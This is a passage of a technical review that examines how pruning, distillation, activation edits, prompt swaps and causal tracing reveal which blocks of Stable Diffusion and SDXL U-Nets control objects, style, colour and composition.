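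The same project measured how much each part of the network matters by removing residual and attention blocks one at a time, then in pairs and triplets. Where a block changes the number of channels, the researchers replaced it with a simple interpolation so that information could still pass through. The middle block and the 8×8 levels on either side of it mattered relatively little, as did the second residual-attention pair at each level of the down path.

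A comparison of pruning rules supports the same conclusion. Two of the rules cut the U-Net to about 495 million parameters. One removed outer blocks and left a model with an FID above 150 that retraining could not fix. The other removed only inner blocks and gave an FID of 16.73 after retraining.

The effect on prompt matching is less clear. The table shows CLIP scores for compressed models after retraining:

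| Removed from the U-Net | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.2958 | 0.3075 |
| Middle block only | – | 0.3093 |
| Some blocks of the down and up paths | 0.2878 | 0.2868 |
| The same blocks and the middle block | 0.2677 | 0.2901 |
| All of these and the rest of the 8×8 levels | 0.2653 | 0.2897 |

In version 1.4, removing the middle block on top of the other cuts lowered the score by 0.020. The earlier cut had removed nearly three times as many parameters but lowered it by only 0.008. The middle block may therefore matter for matching the prompt once other blocks are gone, but in version 2.1 the same step raised the score slightly.

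### Smaller versions of SDXL

Gupta, Jaddipal and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Knowledge Distillation of Stable Diffusion XL Using Layer Level Loss*, cut SDXL's U-Net from 2.6 billion parameters to 1.3 billion in SSD-1B and 0.74 billion in Segmind Vega. They found, as *BK-SDM* had, that they could remove the middle block without greatly affecting quality. Quality dropped less when they removed only its transformer block and second residual block, so they kept the first residual block. They give no scores for this comparison.

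The middle transformer block, mid.0, is the only one that either model loses entirely, but others also lose layers. In SSD-1B, down.2.0, down.2.1, up.0.0 and up.0.1 each keep four of their ten layers, while up.0.2 keeps all ten. In Vega, each of these five blocks keeps two. Gupta and colleagues chose which layers to remove by looking at outputs and applying rules of thumb.

They then retrained SSD-1B for 251,000 steps, using SDXL and two fine-tuned versions of it in turn as teachers. In a blind study with 1,540 users, SSD-1B won 52.8 per cent of 1,000 comparisons with SDXL. That margin could be due to chance. The fine-tuned teachers and the training data, which included pictures from the image generator Midjourney, may also have made SSD-1B's pictures more attractive, regardless of its architecture.

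Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LAPTOP-Diff*, compared SSD-1B and Vega with one of those fine-tuned teachers, using learned measures of human preference that take the prompt into account. On ImageReward, the teacher scored 0.995, SSD-1B 0.925 and Vega 0.779. On PickScore, SSD-1B scored 8 per cent below the teacher and Vega 12 per cent below. SSD-1B's losses were small for a network half the teacher's size.

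*KOALA* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes a second family of compressed models. KOALA-1B keeps the middle transformer block but shortens it to six layers, while KOALA-700M removes the whole middle block. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SDXL had an ImageReward of 0.519, KOALA-1B 0.260 and KOALA-700M 0.230. Most of the drop from SDXL therefore appears in KOALA-1B, which still has a middle block. The further drop in KOALA-700M is not all due to removing the block, since that model also has fewer layers elsewhere.

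Zhang and colleagues' own method, LAPTOP-Diff, replaces human judgement with a measurement. It takes out one layer at a time and records the average squared change in the noise estimate, E‖ε_without − ε_original‖². An algorithm then looks for the set of layers with the smallest total change that frees the required number of parameters. The table compares its half-size version of SDXL with the hand-designed models:

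| Transformer layers kept | SDXL | SSD-1B | Vega | KOALA-700M | LAPTOP-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down path, 64×64 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Down path, 32×32 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Middle block | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Up path, 32×32 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Up path, 64×64 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The algorithm removed 18 of the 20 layers in the down path at 32×32 and 8 of the 10 in the middle block. It kept two thirds of the layers in the up path at the same resolution and both residual blocks in the middle block. The attention layers in SDXL's middle block therefore seem less necessary than those just after it, but at least as necessary as those just before it.

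### Why retraining weakens the inference

Compression projects usually retrain by distillation, in which the smaller network is trained to reproduce the original's noise estimates and internal features. This changes every remaining block. If the middle block originally supplied the composition, retraining could shift that role to up.0.0, and the finished model might work just as well. That result would show that a U-Net can work without a middle block, but it wouldn't show whether the original relied on its middle block for composition.

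Retraining can teach a network a lot. In one *BK-SDM* experiment, a compact version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 was distilled on only 220,000 captioned images, and it reached a CLIP score of 0.232 when it started from random weights, compared with 0.290 when it started from the original weights.

The scores of a model without its middle block also depend on how much it was retrained. *Random Conditioning with Distillation for Data-Efficient Diffusion Model Compression* (2025) used the KOALA-700M design with less training than Lee and colleagues had given it. The best version had an FID of 21.45 and a CLIP score of 0.291, compared with 13.04 and 0.326 for SDXL.

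Lee and colleagues tested which level of SDXL provides the most useful features for training another model. They trained KOALA-1B to match SDXL's self-attention features at one level at a time and scored the results on HPSv2, a measure of human preference. The score was 25.53 without any matching, 25.66 with matching at the middle block, and 26.52 with matching at the first level of the up path. This is weaker evidence about location than it seems, because a training signal in the up path also adjusts the earlier blocks that feed into it.

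Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in their single-layer measurements by using the original weights. They also found that the sum of the changes from removing layers separately was a good predictor of the change from removing them together, even when they removed up to 90 per cent of the network. It therefore seems unlikely that removals often look harmless only because other layers supply the same thing. If they did, removing several layers together would do far more damage than the separate measurements suggest. However, a small squared error in the noise estimate could still hide a change that matters to the image's meaning.

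The effect of a removal also depends on image size. Ren, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Resolution Diffusion Models via Network Pruning*, improved SDXL's images at 512×512, a size it handles badly, by deleting some of its weights and amplifying the resulting change. The method lowered FID from 83.8 to 37.9 at that size but left it almost unchanged at 1024×1024.

The effect of removing deep layers also depends on the task. *PocketSR* (2025) and *SlimDiffSR* (2026) adapt diffusion models to super-resolution, the sharpening of a low-resolution picture. Both prune the deepest parts of the U-Net with little harm to the results, but neither concludes that those parts lack high-level content. *PocketSR* suggests that they process layout and style, which matter less when the model starts from an existing picture. Harmless removal therefore doesn't settle whether the deep layers process high-level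 content, because the model may get that content from elsewhere.

### Routes round the bottleneck

When the middle block is missing, the up path receives the down path's output directly. It still receives the skip connections, and its cross-attention layers take in the prompt again. In SDXL, 36 of the 70 cross-attention layers are in the up path.

Schaerf and colleagues find that, of Stable Diffusion's skip connections, those from the third level of the down path (16×16) carry most of the spatial information. Of the two that matter most, replacing the one nearer the bottleneck transferred only the structure of the main object, and replacing its neighbour alone changed little. Replacing both transferred the layout of the whole picture, and on a style-transfer benchmark it preserved the original picture better than seven of nine other methods. The third level has cross-attention, so the prompt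 can influence this layout before it leaves the down path. The skip connections can then carry the layout to the up path without it passing through the 8×8 levels.

The skip connections nearest the bottleneck seem less important. *BK-SDM* reports that setting them to zero barely changed the scores, which is consistent with the results of Schaerf and colleagues' swaps.

The earlier scaling experiments in *FreeU* compared the skip connections with the main stream where the two meet in the up path. Strengthening the main stream clearly improved the pictures, while changing the strength of the skip connections made almost no difference. But the main stream there combines output from the down path, the middle block and, further along, earlier up-path blocks, so the result is not evidence for the middle block in particular. *F-scheduler* (2025) adds that FreeU changes the effective size of the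 sampler's steps, so some of its benefit may have little to do with the features themselves.

Lim and colleagues (2026) extended such tests to the down path and h-space. Amplifying the down blocks added detail but could change what the picture showed. Adjustments worked well only at the deepest level, probably because each down block feeds both a skip connection and everything after it.

Lim and colleagues sharply reduced randomly chosen entries of SDXL's bottleneck activation, or h-space, early in denoising. Reducing 10 per cent of the entries raised FID only from 18.86 to 18.92, and reducing half raised it to 20.59. The content of the pictures remained largely intact. Reducing the 10 per cent of entries that departed most from their recent average had a larger effect. FID hardly changed, but a measure of anatomical errors, such as extra fingers, fell from 0.227 to 0.074.

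SDXL's bottleneck thus seems to tolerate much random damage but remain sensitive to well-chosen changes. However, the intervention began after the first three denoising steps, so the noisy latent may already have contained some of the composition. The intervention also altered the state at the bottleneck, not the middle block's update.

### How an editable state can have a dispensable update

At first sight, these results conflict with the success of Asyrp, which can add a smile by shifting the bottleneck activation. The distinction between state and update offers a way to reconcile them. Let D be the state before the middle block, T the block's total update, Δ an editor's shift and F everything that happens later in the network. For small changes,

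effect of the edit: F(D + T + Δ) − F(D + T) ≈ J·Δ

effect of the removal: F(D) − F(D + T) ≈ −J·T

The matrix J measures how strongly the later layers respond to each direction in the state. An editor looks for a shift Δ that they respond to strongly. Removing the block removes its own update T, which may be small or point mostly in directions that have little effect. In that case, the removal will do little harm even though the edit will work.

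The meaning then most likely comes from the down path, which has already processed the prompt in a text-to-image model. Its blocks may encode the objects and composition in D, which reaches the up path with or without the middle block. The editing results are consistent with this, since shifts made just before the middle block also worked.

This is only an inference, because the clearest semantic edits come from models of faces, whereas the removal tests come mostly from Stable Diffusion and SDXL. Alternatively, removing the block may damage meaning in ways that FID and the Inception Score don't detect, or later blocks may take in the same content from the prompt.

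A direct test would use one model with its original weights. The experimenter would find a shift that adds, say, a smile, then set the middle block's update to zero and apply the same shift at the entrance to the up path. If the inference is right, the smile should still appear at about the same strength.

A second step would swap the state D and the update T separately between pictures generated from different prompts, while keeping the skip connections and the up path's prompts fixed. One run would combine D from a picture of a dog with T from a picture of a car, and another would do the reverse. People who had not seen the prompts would then describe the results. If the objects they described matched the picture that supplied D, the down path would be the main source of the meaning at the bottleneck; if they matched the picture that supplied T, the middle block would be supplying it. Surkov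 and colleagues ran a related test by ablating each of SDXL Turbo's 11 transformer blocks, but the swap would separate the two sources more directly.

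## Giving one block a different prompt

A prompt swap tests part of the U-Net without changing any of its weights. The experimenter gives prompt B to one block, or to a few layers, and prompt A to the rest. If the picture shows the object that B names, the text entering at that point determined the object. Deleting a block is more disruptive because it changes what every later block receives, and retraining then changes the later blocks themselves.

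In ordinary sampling the U-Net computes U(x | t, p) from the noisy latent x, the time step t and a single prompt p. *P+* extends this to a separate prompt for each of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

U(x | t, p₁, p₂, …, p₁₆)

In a swap, pᵢ is B for the chosen layers and A for all the others.

At every step of this test, some layers push the noise estimate towards one prompt's picture while the rest push it towards the other's. Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the prompts' influence (*P+* uses a scale of 7.5), and the next step starts from a latent that already leans towards one picture. A modest early advantage may therefore determine which prompt the final picture follows. The layers given the other prompt may still contribute to the picture when every layer has the same prompt.

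### Object and colour in Stable Diffusion

The first experiment in *P+* used the prompts "red cube" and "green lizard". When the coarse (low-resolution) layers received "green lizard" and the others received "red cube", the model generated a red lizard. When the prompts were swapped, it generated a green cube. In both cases, the subject came from the prompt given to the coarse layers and the colour from the prompt given to the other layers.

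The coarse group in this experiment had only three layers: the last 16×16 layer of the down path, the 8×8 layer in the middle block and the first 16×16 layer of the up path. So three of the 16 layers were enough to set the subject. But they changed together, so the result doesn't show how much the middle-block layer contributed.

In a larger experiment, the researchers first gave prompt B to the middle layer alone, then added the five 16×16 layers one at a time, and finally added the remaining ten layers together. They used 64 random pairs of prompts such as "green bicycle, oil painting", drawn from lists of 13 objects, 11 colours and 7 styles. For each pair and each group of layers, they generated eight pictures and measured their CLIP similarity to each prompt's object, colour and style separately.

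The object followed prompt B once the coarse layers received it, but the colour changed fully only when every layer did. Style fell in between, which *P+* explains by saying that style involves both shape and texture. However, the last step of the experiment switches all the 32×32 and 64×64 layers at once, so it can't show which of the two resolutions sets the colour.

The same researchers also measured how much attention each layer gives to each word in the prompt. They combined 50 objects with 20 adjectives, such as "fluffy" and "rustic", in two word orders, and generated eight pictures for each of the 2,000 prompts. Layers at 8×8 and 16×16 gave proportionally more attention to the object word, and layers at 32×32 and 64×64 gave more to the adjective. This agrees with the swaps but is weaker evidence, because an attention weight shows which word a layer draws on, not how much that word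 changes the picture.

*P+* can also learn a separate made-up word for each layer from a few photographs of an object, then mix the words learned from two objects. When the first object's words went to the same three layers as in the lizard experiment, the result kept more of that object's geometry. When they went only to the middle layer and the first 16×16 layer of the up path, the second object's appearance became more dominant. The last 16×16 layer of the down path therefore seems to add something to shape that the other two don't fully supply, although the evidence consists of example pictures.

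### Swapping by layer and by time step

A prompt swap that lasts throughout denoising can hide differences in timing. In *An Image is Worth Multiple Words*, Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt by both layer and denoising stage, again in Stable Diffusion. They numbered the 16 cross-attention layers L1 to L16 in the order they run, so L7 is the 8×8 layer in the middle block.

In their main example, the five 64×64 layers always received a prompt for a blue sitting lizard in graffiti style. The other prompts changed during denoising:

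| Stage of denoising | Layers L6–L9 | Layers L3–L5 and L10–L13 |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | green, cow, standing | red, lizard, sitting, oil painting |
| Second fifth | green, cat, sitting | red, lizard, sitting, oil painting |
| Third and fourth fifths | green, cat, sitting | white, lizard, sitting, graffiti |
| Last fifth | green, cow, sitting | white, lizard, sitting, graffiti |

The model drew a red standing cat in the style of an oil painting. The cat came from the prompt given to L6–L9 in the middle stages. Its standing posture came from the first-stage prompt for the same layers, which described a cow. The red colour and oil-painting style came from the prompts given to L3–L5 and L10–L13 in the first two stages. Nothing in the picture came from the prompt given to the 64×64 layers or from the prompts used in the last stage.

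Other examples showed the same pattern. In one, L6–L9 received "cat, standing" in the first stage and prompts for a cow in the next two, while the other layers received an empty prompt throughout. The result was a standing cow. In another, L6–L9 began with a prompt for a red ball on a table, while the layers around them began with a prompt for a blue ball under a table. The model drew a blue ball on a table.

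These results refine the account in *P+*. Colour does depend on layers outside the coarsest group, but the 64×64 layers seem to have little effect on it. It depends on the 32×32 layers, the first 16×16 layer on the way down and the last 16×16 layer on the way up. So even in the older model, object and colour are not divided strictly by resolution.

Agarwal and colleagues also concluded that only the 16×16 layers determine the layout of the picture, which would exclude the middle block, L7. They based this on attention maps from the first stage, where those of L6, L8 and L9 showed the layout most clearly. But L7's map is 8×8, and 64 cells could hardly show a clear outline even if L7 did influence the layout. Changing the prompt at L7 alone during the first stage would be a better test.

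The layer-and-stage analysis rests on worked examples with no count of how often the pattern fails. There is some indirect numerical support from the image-generation method that Agarwal and colleagues built on it, called MATTE. MATTE learns one made-up word each for the colour, style, object and layout of a reference picture, and inserts each word only at the layers and stages where the analysis places that property. To test how well the words stay separate, the researchers took one property from the reference picture and another from an ordinary prompt, and then measured CLIP similarity:

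| Pair of properties | *P+* (by layer) | ProSpect (by stage) | MATTE (by both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and object | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Layout and colour | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Colour and style | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

MATTE scored highest on every pair, as expected if the analysis is roughly right. But it also trains with two extra loss terms that push the words apart, so some of its advantage does not come from location. Without those terms, the similarity between pictures made with the learned colour word and pictures in the true colours fell from 0.71 to 0.62.

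### Swapping whole blocks in SDXL

Frenkel and colleagues extended the prompt swap to SDXL while developing B-LoRA, a method for separating a picture's style from its content. They swapped whole transformer blocks instead of single layers and tested the six inner blocks at 32×32, which they label W1 (down.2.0) to W6 (up.0.2). According to the code file *blora utils*, B-LoRA uses the first attention block of the up path (W4, or up.0.0) for content and the second (W5, or up.0.1) for style.

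The analysis used 400 pairs of prompts. For each swap, the researchers measured the CLIP similarity between the picture and prompt B, which only one block received. They used colour as a proxy for style.

The object depended most on blocks 2 and 4, and the colour on block 5:

| Label in Frenkel and colleagues | Transformer block | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| W2 | down.2.1 | Strong influence on the object |
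| W3 | mid.0 (the middle block) | Object unchanged in the paper's illustration |
| W4 | up.0.0 | Strong influence on the object |
| W5 | up.0.1 | Strong influence on colour |

The two blocks with the most influence on the object are the middle block's immediate neighbours. When Frenkel and colleagues swapped the prompt in the middle block alone, the picture still showed the original object. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the object scores, which other blocks dominated.

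This is stronger evidence against the middle block as the main site of high-level content than anything from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In that model, the middle block could have less influence simply because it has only one cross-attention layer. SDXL's six inner blocks have the same number of attention layers and the same resolution, so neither factor can explain why mid.0 has less influence than down.2.1 and up.0.0.

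The colour result also suggests that a block's position matters separately from its resolution. Block 5 works at 32×32, like the blocks that set the object, and differs from block 4 mainly in running later. InstantStyle, a style-transfer method developed at about the same time, also uses block 5 for style. However, Frenkel and colleagues compared only the six inner blocks, so the five blocks at 64×64 may also affect colour.

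If every block had a fixed weight and the picture followed whichever prompt had more total weight, a block could determine the object alone only by outweighing all the others combined. Blocks 2 and 4 can't both do that, so their high average scores must reflect something less absolute. Each block may determine the object for only some pairs of prompts, the pictures may mix the two objects, or one block's influence may depend on what another has already done. An average CLIP score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

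### Content outside the content block

Calling up.0.0 "the content block" would go further than the swaps justify. In a later experiment, Frenkel and colleagues used LoRA to learn a word [c] for the content of one picture and a word [s] for the style of another. They then compared five ways of distributing the prompts:

| Prompt for the selected block | Prompt for all other blocks |
|---|---|
| None selected | "A [c] in [s] style" |
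| up.0.0: "A [c]" | "A [s]" |
| up.0.1: "A [s]" | "A [c]" |
| up.0.0: "A [c]" | "A [c] in [s] style" |
| up.0.1: "A [s]" | "A [c] in [s] style" |

The fourth arrangement often worked best, especially for complex scenes with many elements. It differs from the second only by also giving the content word to the other blocks. If the content word affected the image only through up.0.0, this change would make little difference. The improvement suggests that the word also has an effect through the other blocks, though the test used fine-tuned weights and its results are example pictures.

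Experiments that trained different pairs of blocks support the same conclusion. Frenkel and colleagues found that training LoRA weights in blocks 4 and 5 gave the best reconstruction of a picture. Blocks 2 and 5 gave a satisfactory reconstruction, but block 5 had to learn content details that block 2 had missed, so content and style were less separate. Block 2 can therefore strongly influence the object when its prompt is swapped, but still be worse than block 4 at storing all the object's details. *UnZipLoRA* (2025), a related method, reports that one content block is enough for fairly simple pictures but not for those with fine-grained detail, and adds another block for content.

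The SDXL block swaps directly support a claim about the identity of the main object, but they provide much less evidence about the scene around it, which "content" also covers. Comparing two named objects doesn't show which block places the object in the frame, arranges several objects or draws the background. The tests of posture and position by Agarwal and colleagues come closer to measuring composition, but they concern the older model.

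### What a prompt swap can miss

A swap changes only the text that enters at the chosen block. Let D be the state that reaches block i, Tᵢ the block's update and J the sensitivity of the picture to that update. For a small change,

effect of the swap ≈ J · [Tᵢ(D, B) − Tᵢ(D, A)]

Any part of the update that is the same for both prompts cancels out. For example, a block might use an animal's rough position in D to compute where the legs should go, without using the prompt. The block's update could be essential to the composition, but the difference in brackets would be zero. The block would still affect the picture, because D itself depends on text that entered earlier.

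Such work is plausible, because a transformer block also contains self-attention, which doesn't take the prompt as input. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) summarises earlier studies of U-Nets as showing that cross-attention brings in semantic and compositional information from the prompt, while self-attention has more to do with spatial layout. The middle block could therefore arrange content that the prompt introduced at down.2.1, and swapping the prompt at mid.0 would not reveal this.

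Wang, Stergiou and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-retained low-rank adapters for weather synthesis*, argue that text swaps alone don't reveal effects on structure, and test SDXL with picture outlines instead. They use ControlNet, an add-on network built from a copy of the U-Net's down path and middle block. It processes an edge drawing and feeds the resulting signals into the original U-Net at several points. The prompt is "A photo of a [category name]", and the edges come from pictures of about two dozen kinds of object, mostly against plain backgrounds. They set one signal to zero at a time, then keep only one signal and set all the others to zero.

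Without the signal at the middle block, a cormorant disappeared, a teapot became unrecognisable and an iguana came out too large. With only that signal, SDXL recovered most of the structure. This seems at first to contradict the prompt swaps, because here the middle block appears most important.

However, the two experiments measure different things. ControlNet passes the edges through its own copies of the down path and the middle block before SDXL receives the signal. Wang and colleagues' formula adds this signal to a block's output, so at the middle block it changes the state that enters the up path. The result shows that the up path responds strongly to structural information at this point, much as the h-space edits showed for expressions. It doesn't show that SDXL's own middle block produces such information without ControlNet.

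In a follow-up experiment in the same study, Wang and colleagues trained LoRA weights in the middle block to preserve the structure of photographs while changing the weather. These weights allowed stronger weather effects than the "content" weights trained with the B-LoRA set-up, but preserved slightly less structure. The middle block can evidently learn to help preserve structure, but this comparison gives some reason to doubt that structure belongs there in particular.

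Swapping the prompt in one block at a time, like removing one block at a time, can miss blocks that duplicate each other. If three blocks have equal influence and the picture shows the object named in most of their prompts, changing the prompt in any one of them leaves the object the same, but changing it in any two replaces the object.

At least one other image generator has this kind of duplication. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies a diffusion transformer, which stacks similar blocks without the U-Net's narrowing and widening. In the later part of that network, disturbing any one block except the last had little effect because the blocks after it compensated. Bypassing all the intermediate blocks in that part at once severely weakened the match between picture and prompt. A series of negative results from single blocks can therefore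 be misleading. This doesn't establish that SDXL's blocks are redundant, since the intervention and the architecture both differ from those in the SDXL swaps.

The obvious remedy for SDXL is to swap several blocks at once. The six inner blocks allow 15 pairs and 64 assignments of two prompts, few enough to test them all. The most useful comparison would give prompt B to both down.2.1 and up.0.0, first with prompt A in the middle block, mid.0, and then with prompt B there too. If the second version followed prompt B more closely, mid.0 would be contributing something that did not show when it was swapped alone. Basu and colleagues instead search for a window of adjacent cross-attention layers that controls a concept.

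## Searching all cross-attention layers for the ones that control a concept

Swapping the prompt in only a few blocks doesn't show whether untested layers matter more. A systematic search intervenes on every layer, or every short run of layers, and scores each result the same way. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues published two such searches, the first restoring stored activations and the second swapping prompts.

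### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Causal tracing comes from research on language models, where it suggested that a few neighbouring layers hold factual knowledge. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method compares three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh". The researchers store the activation of every layer at every denoising step.
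2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the words "Van Gogh", and the style disappears from the picture.
3. In the restored run, they keep the corrupted prompt but replace one layer's activation with the stored clean one at every step. If the style returns, they call that layer a causal state.

They compare each picture x with the original caption c:

indirect effect of layer i = CLIP(x_restored,i , c) − CLIP(x_corrupted , c)

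The second term is the same for every layer, so the first is enough to rank them. People judged the restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute. The researchers then set the threshold for a high score at the lowest average CLIP score among the layers that worked for all ten prompts.

The search covered 70 layers: 26 in the down path, 5 in the middle block and 39 in the up path. These include residual blocks as well as self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward layers, each counted separately, so the match with SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers is a coincidence. Basu and colleagues used 168 captions for objects, 560 each for style and colour, and 56 for actions. They left out viewpoint and the number of objects because Stable Diffusion often gets these wrong even with an intact prompt.

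They found causal states throughout the U-Net, most densely in the up path. Different attributes had different sets of causal states, as these examples show:

| Attribute | A layer that restored it | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Second residual block at the second level of the down path | 32×32 |
| Colour | Feed-forward layer at the second level of the down path | 32×32 |
| Style | First self-attention layer in the network | 64×64 |
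| Action | Cross-attention layer in the middle block | 8×8 |

The middle block's cross-attention layer restored actions such as running and eating, but not objects, colour or style. An action determines an animal's posture, so this result is evidence that the layer has some influence over composition, but not that it determines the animal's identity. The evidence for actions is weaker than for the other attributes because the 56 captions combine only 14 animals with four actions.

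Cross-attention layers otherwise seemed unimportant, and much of the knowledge appeared to be in residual blocks and self-attention layers. This is surprising because the prompt enters Stable Diffusion's U-Net only through cross-attention. One reason is that restoring one cross-attention layer leaves the other 15 with a corrupted prompt.

### What a restored activation brings with it

The result for style raises a more serious problem. Self-attention comes before cross-attention in each transformer block, so the network's first self-attention layer runs before any text has entered. Its output depends only on the noisy latent and the time step.

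If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, this layer's activations are identical at the first step. They can differ later only because the clean latent has begun to look like a Van Gogh. Restoring the layer therefore gives the corrupted run information about an image that the whole network has already begun to generate in that style. The experiment doesn't support Basu and colleagues' (2023) description of the layer as storing knowledge about style.

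The same leak affects all the other layers, because each stored activation reflects the clean latent at its time step. It is probably largest for residual blocks, because copying a residual block's output replaces the whole state, while copying an attention layer's output replaces only an update to that state.

This could explain why the residual block listed for objects in the table restored all four attributes, a result Basu describes in *Interpretable Generative AI*, a talk on both studies. In the 2023 study, the researchers also tested this block with a harsher corruption. They replaced the entire encoded prompt with noise at every later cross-attention layer, then restored the block's activation. The right objects still appeared in their example pictures.

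The state halfway through the down path can thus carry enough information to draw the object without further input from the prompt. That information may come from the clean latent, earlier text layers or the block itself, and causal tracing doesn't separate these sources. A better test would store activations from a clean prompt applied to the corrupted run's own latent at each step. Restoring a layer would then add the effect of the text without adding information from the clean run's image.

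The text encoder had only one causal state, the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject, such as "bottle" in "photo of a bottle in a room". Basu and colleagues checked this by editing the weights of each self-attention layer to remove a concept. Editing the first layer removed the concept, while editing any of the other 11 left it in the pictures.

### Tracing in newer models

In their follow-up, Basu and colleagues (2024) applied causal tracing to SDXL and to DeepFloyd IF, which uses a large language model as its text encoder. They found that only about 5 per cent of SDXL's U-Net layers were causal and that DeepFloyd's U-Net had no relevant causal layers. They also did not find the single causal state in the text encoder that they had found earlier in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1.

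The 5 per cent is a share of 227 layers in SDXL, not of the 70 cross-attention layers alone, so about 11 layers were causal. The 227 consist of 70 self-attention, 70 cross-attention and 70 feed-forward layers, plus 17 residual blocks.

Single-layer tests can miss layers that share a task, so finding so few causal layers in SDXL may not mean that it keeps each concept in a small part of the network. If an object appears only when several layers of a block receive a clean prompt, restoring the prompt to one layer at a time will reveal none of them. This problem is more likely in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.4 because each of SDXL's inner blocks has ten cross-attention layers instead of one.

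### LocoGen

Basu and colleagues (2024) therefore developed LocoGen, which changes several neighbouring layers together. It is a prompt swap applied systematically to the whole network. For each attribute, the researchers write pairs of prompts: an original Tᵢ, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and an altered T′ᵢ, such as "a painting of a house". The search then works as follows:

1. Choose a window size m. A model with M cross-attention layers has M − m + 1 windows of that size.
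2. For each window, generate N pictures. The layers inside the window receive T′ᵢ and all the others receive Tᵢ.
3. Average the CLIP scores for the window starting at layer j:

   s(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ CLIP(xᵢ(j), Tᵢ)

4. For style and objects, keep the window with the lowest score, because a poor match with the original prompt suggests that the attribute has gone.
5. Use the smallest m whose best window passes a chosen threshold.

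For facts, such as who is president of the United States, the altered prompt contains an updated answer. The score then compares the picture with T′ᵢ, and the window with the highest score is selected. SDXL has 66 windows of five layers, and testing every window of one to five layers would require 340 sets of pictures.

Basu and colleagues say LocoGen measures a direct effect, while causal tracing measures an indirect one. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt for the whole model and measures how much of the damage one clean activation can undo. LocoGen changes the text entering a few layers and measures the change in the image. "Direct" is rather loose here, because the altered text still acts through all later layers and denoising steps.

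Two practical differences between LocoGen and tracing matter more. LocoGen inserts only text, so content from a second image can't leak in through a stored latent. It also starts from an intact prompt and removes the attribute's name at certain layers to test whether the model needs it there, whereas tracing starts from a damaged prompt and tests whether restoring one layer is enough to repair the damage.

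LocoGen therefore sets quite a strict test. When intervening on a five-layer window removes a character from an SDXL picture, it does so even though the other 65 cross-attention layers and the separate route for the pooled prompt vector still receive the character's name. But a low CLIP score could also mean that the intervention spoiled the picture in some other way, so the researchers also needed people to look at the results.

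Evaluators compared 132 pairs of pictures, each with one picture from the original model and one from the model with the swapped window. Their judgements agreed with LocoGen in 92.58 per cent of cases. This confirms that the selected windows change the intended attribute, but not that they are the only windows that do, because LocoGen keeps only the best one.

DeepFloyd was again the exception, because its best window of layers depended on the prompt. Across four examples, the window started at layer 6, 12 or 16, and it differed even between two prompts of the same kind. An editor therefore could not look up a fixed location for style or facts in advance.

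### From layer numbers to blocks

LocoGen's results become comparable with the block swaps once the layer numbers are matched to transformer blocks. It is unclear whether the published starting positions count from 0 or from 1, but this makes no difference to the main conclusions:

| Model | Attribute | Start | m | Layers if counting from 0 | Layers if counting from 1 | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
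| SDXL | Objects | 15 | 5 | 15–19 | 14–18 | down.2.1 |
| SDXL | Style | 45 | 3 | 45–47 | 44–46 | up.0.1 |
| SDXL | Facts | 45 | 5 | 45–49 | 44–48 | up.0.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Objects and facts | 6 | 2 | 6–7 | 5–6 | Middle block and one neighbouring 16×16 layer |

The layer ranges use the same zero-based numbering as the earlier table of SDXL's blocks, where the middle block, mid.0, holds layers 24–33.

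None of SDXL's three windows includes a layer of the middle block. The object window is in the block just before it, and the style window is two blocks after it. Frenkel and colleagues had already found the first of these two blocks important for objects and the second for colour, using different prompts and a different scoring method. This agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of its method.

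The remaining difference is that up.0.0 strongly influenced the object in the block swaps but does not appear in LocoGen's results. It may have come second in LocoGen's search. The meaning of "object" also differs, since Frenkel and colleagues swapped one object for another, whereas LocoGen's examples include particular characters, such as R2D2 and Snoopy. Removing R2D2 may still leave a robot of roughly the same shape.

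LocoGen also can't select layers on both sides of the middle block without including the middle block. The last layer of down.2.1 is number 23 and the first of up.0.0 is number 34, so a window that reaches both must have at least 12 layers, ten of them in mid.0. If the object depended on text entering on both sides of the middle block, a search limited to short windows would find only one side.

The result for facts is the hardest to fit into a simple division between meaning and detail. Knowing who is president is about as abstract as anything in a prompt, yet the window for facts begins where the window for style begins. One explanation is that this knowledge appears in a picture as a face, which can change while the pose, suit and background stay the same. Abstract knowledge in the prompt may therefore enter the picture as fairly local visual detail.

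### Why Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL differ

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best window for objects and facts includes the middle block however the layers are numbered. This is consistent with the *P+* experiment with three coarse layers. Like that experiment, it doesn't show how much the middle block contributes on its own, because the window also contains a neighbouring layer.

The arrangement of layers may explain the difference. If an object's identity is determined at the lowest resolution in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt can influence it there only through the middle block. In SDXL, 20 text layers at the lowest resolution run before the middle block, so the prompt may already have determined the object's identity by then.

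Block length also affects what the search can find. Two adjacent layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually lie in different blocks, so its results are bound to look less specific than those for SDXL, where a five-layer window often fits inside one block.

However, a difference in architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Stable Diffusion 2.1 arranges its cross-attention layers in the same order as version 1.5. In Basu and colleagues' four examples from version 2.1, three windows start at layer 8, which is past the middle block under either numbering, and one starts at layer 7. The two versions use different text encoders and training, and either difference could shift the best window by a layer or two, which is enough to matter for a claim about a block with only one cross-attention layer.

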